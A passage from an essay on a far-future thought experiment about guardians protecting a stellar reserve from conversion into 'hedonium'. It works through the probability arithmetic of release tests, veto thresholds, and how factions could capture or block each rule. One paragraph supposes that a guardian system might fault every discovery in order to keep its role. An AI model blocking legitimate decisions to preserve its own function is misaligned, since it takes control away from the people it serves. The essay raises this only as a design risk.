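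These trials may not teach anyone much. If hedonists have already converted billions of galaxies, converting one more star will add almost nothing to the evidence about whether hedonium feels anything. A trial would show whether the hedonists could be trusted to stay within the area they were given, but it would require letting their machines inside the boundary, where a captor could use them. The guardians could keep the machines out by shipping the fuel out of the reserve, though they would lose some of it in transport.

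A better source of new evidence would be several groups that had studied the same question without communicating. Ten groups that read each other's arguments and reach the same conclusion may only have followed the most persuasive group, but it is harder to attribute their agreement to fashion or bribery if they reached it separately. Groups in a galaxy are easy to isolate, since a message between two that are 50,000 light years apart would take at least 50,000 years to arrive. They could start with the same data and commit to a verdict on the same date.

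Separate groups can still make the same mistake, just as similar veto holders can. If human-like minds tend to see feeling in anything that fluently describes its own happiness, ten isolated groups of them could all accept hedonium that felt nothing. Including very different minds would help, but the founders might not know which differences mattered.

### Telling learning from capture

In a hypothetical case, the guardians receive 1,000 demands for release over the reserve's history, and 100 of these reflect real discoveries. The other 900 come from rulers who want fuel, populations whose designers chose their values, and people who are honestly mistaken. The guardians' test passes 90 per cent of the real discoveries and 10 per cent of the rest. It therefore passes 90 demands of each kind, so a demand that passes has only a 50 per cent chance of reflecting a real discovery.

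| Independent tests passed | Real discoveries remaining, out of 100 | Other demands remaining, out of 900 | Chance that a demand is a real discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 73 | 0.9 | 98.8% |
| 4 | 66 | 0.09 | 99.9% |

The number of tests to require depends on how bad a wrongful release is compared with a wrongful refusal. If it is 99 times as bad, the guardians should open the reserve only when a discovery is more than 99 per cent likely to be real, which requires passing four tests. About a third of real discoveries would fail at least one of the four, although the discoverers could return with better evidence.

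The result also depends on what share of demands rest on a real discovery. If only one in 1,000 does, a demand that passes two tests has about a 7.5 per cent chance of being genuine, and one that passes four has about an 87 per cent chance. The founders could not know this share in advance, but it would probably be low, because anyone who wanted the reserve would have a reason to claim a discovery.

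Repeated attempts make a false demand more likely to succeed. A false demand has a 1 per cent chance of passing two tests, so a faction that made 69 such demands would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. The guardians should therefore refuse to hear a demand again without new evidence, and should require more tests from petitioners who have failed often.

These figures assume that the tests are independent. If half of the false demands that passed the first test also passed the second, perhaps because the same faction had bribed both sets of examiners, two passes would mean a 64 per cent chance of discovery instead of 90 per cent. If the second examiners copied the first, the chance would stay at 50 per cent.

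The guardians could measure how often a test accepted false demands by planting some, with forged data and paid witnesses, among the real ones. If the examiners rejected all of 300 such demands, the guardians could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar frauds would pass. They would learn nothing about kinds of fraud they had not thought of. They also could not measure how often the test rejected correct demands, because they would need demands they knew to be correct, and nobody would know for certain which claims about hedonium's feelings were true.

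A good test would look at how the petitioners came to hold their new view. Their case is stronger if they said in advance which experimental result would change their minds, and if people who had hoped for the opposite result confirmed it. Settlers who conclude that hedonium works, even though they will lose their homes, are more convincing than a company that will get the fuel. The case is weaker if the petitioners edited their own minds before they looked at the evidence, or would have kept believing in hedonium whatever the experiment had shown.

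The guardians could also put the petitioners' reasons to stored copies of the founders. This would help guard against bribery and drift in values, but giving the copies a veto would make the founders' blind spots permanent. It would be safer to treat their opinion as one test among several.

An experiment might conceivably show that hedonium feels pleasure, but it could not establish the hedonists' moral claim that pleasure is all that matters. Later people who came to accept that claim might have made moral progress, or they might have drifted. Either way, they would be sincere, hold different values from the founders, and have arguments for those values. A release rule can help detect bribes, forged data and edited minds, which is well worth doing, but it cannot establish that an honest change of values is an improvement.

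Strict rules against capture also stop people from acting on real discoveries. Suppose that each of 100 holders, deciding independently, has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a real discovery. The chance that all 100 would accept it is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. If they all decided again every century, they would take about 17,000 years on average to agree. They would never agree if even one holder refused on principle.

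Requiring 90 of the 100 holders to agree would let a real discovery through about 99 per cent of the time. A false demand with an 80 per cent chance of persuading each holder would succeed only about 0.6 per cent of the time. But if the false demand were as persuasive as the real discovery, it would pass any threshold just as often.

### How a faction would use each rule

A lawful release is valuable to a faction that wants to convert the reserve because the guardians would stand aside. Without a lawful release, the faction would have to fight its way in, which could use up more energy than the reserve contains. Better physical defences therefore make the release procedure a more attractive target. Opponents of conversion can target it too, to try to make sure that no release ever succeeds.

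| Release rule | How a faction could obtain a false release | How opponents could block a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry unless renewed | Disrupt the renewal vote | Get people to renew out of habit |
| Protection until lifted | Take over the body that can lift it | Keep the question off the agenda |
| Long delay | Hold on to its majority until the delay ends | Restart the clock with each new objection |
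| Small portions | Ask for more after each grant | Prolong the inquiry into each portion |
| Separate groups | Choose their members or their evidence | Set up one group that will always refuse |

The guardians might be among those who oppose a release. A system whose only task is to protect the reserve would have nothing to do after a full release, and human guards would lose their jobs and authority. Either might find fault with every discovery presented to them, so the body that examines the evidence should be separate from the one that controls the boundary.

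Requiring two separate bodies to approve a release makes a wrongful release less likely, but makes it more likely that a justified release will be blocked. If a hedonist faction has an independent 5 per cent chance of controlling each body, its chance of controlling both is 0.25 per cent. But if opponents of conversion have the same chance of controlling each body, they have a 9.75 per cent chance of controlling at least one, which is all they need to block a release.

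The founders could forbid release altogether. A faction would then have no release procedure to take over, though it could still try to reinterpret the ban or break through the defences. People who had made a real discovery would have no lawful way to act on it, and some might join the attackers. Most of the asymmetry argument would also fail, because later people would not be allowed to choose to release the reserve.

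Whoever can change the release rule can also get round it. If a false demand for release has a one in ten chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has one chance in 10,000 of passing them all. A faction that persuaded people to drop three of the tests would raise its chance to one in ten. Changing the tests should therefore be at least as hard as passing them. This must also apply to adding tests, since opponents of conversion could otherwise keep adding more. If real discoveries had a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, 99 per cent of them would fail at least one of 44 independent tests.
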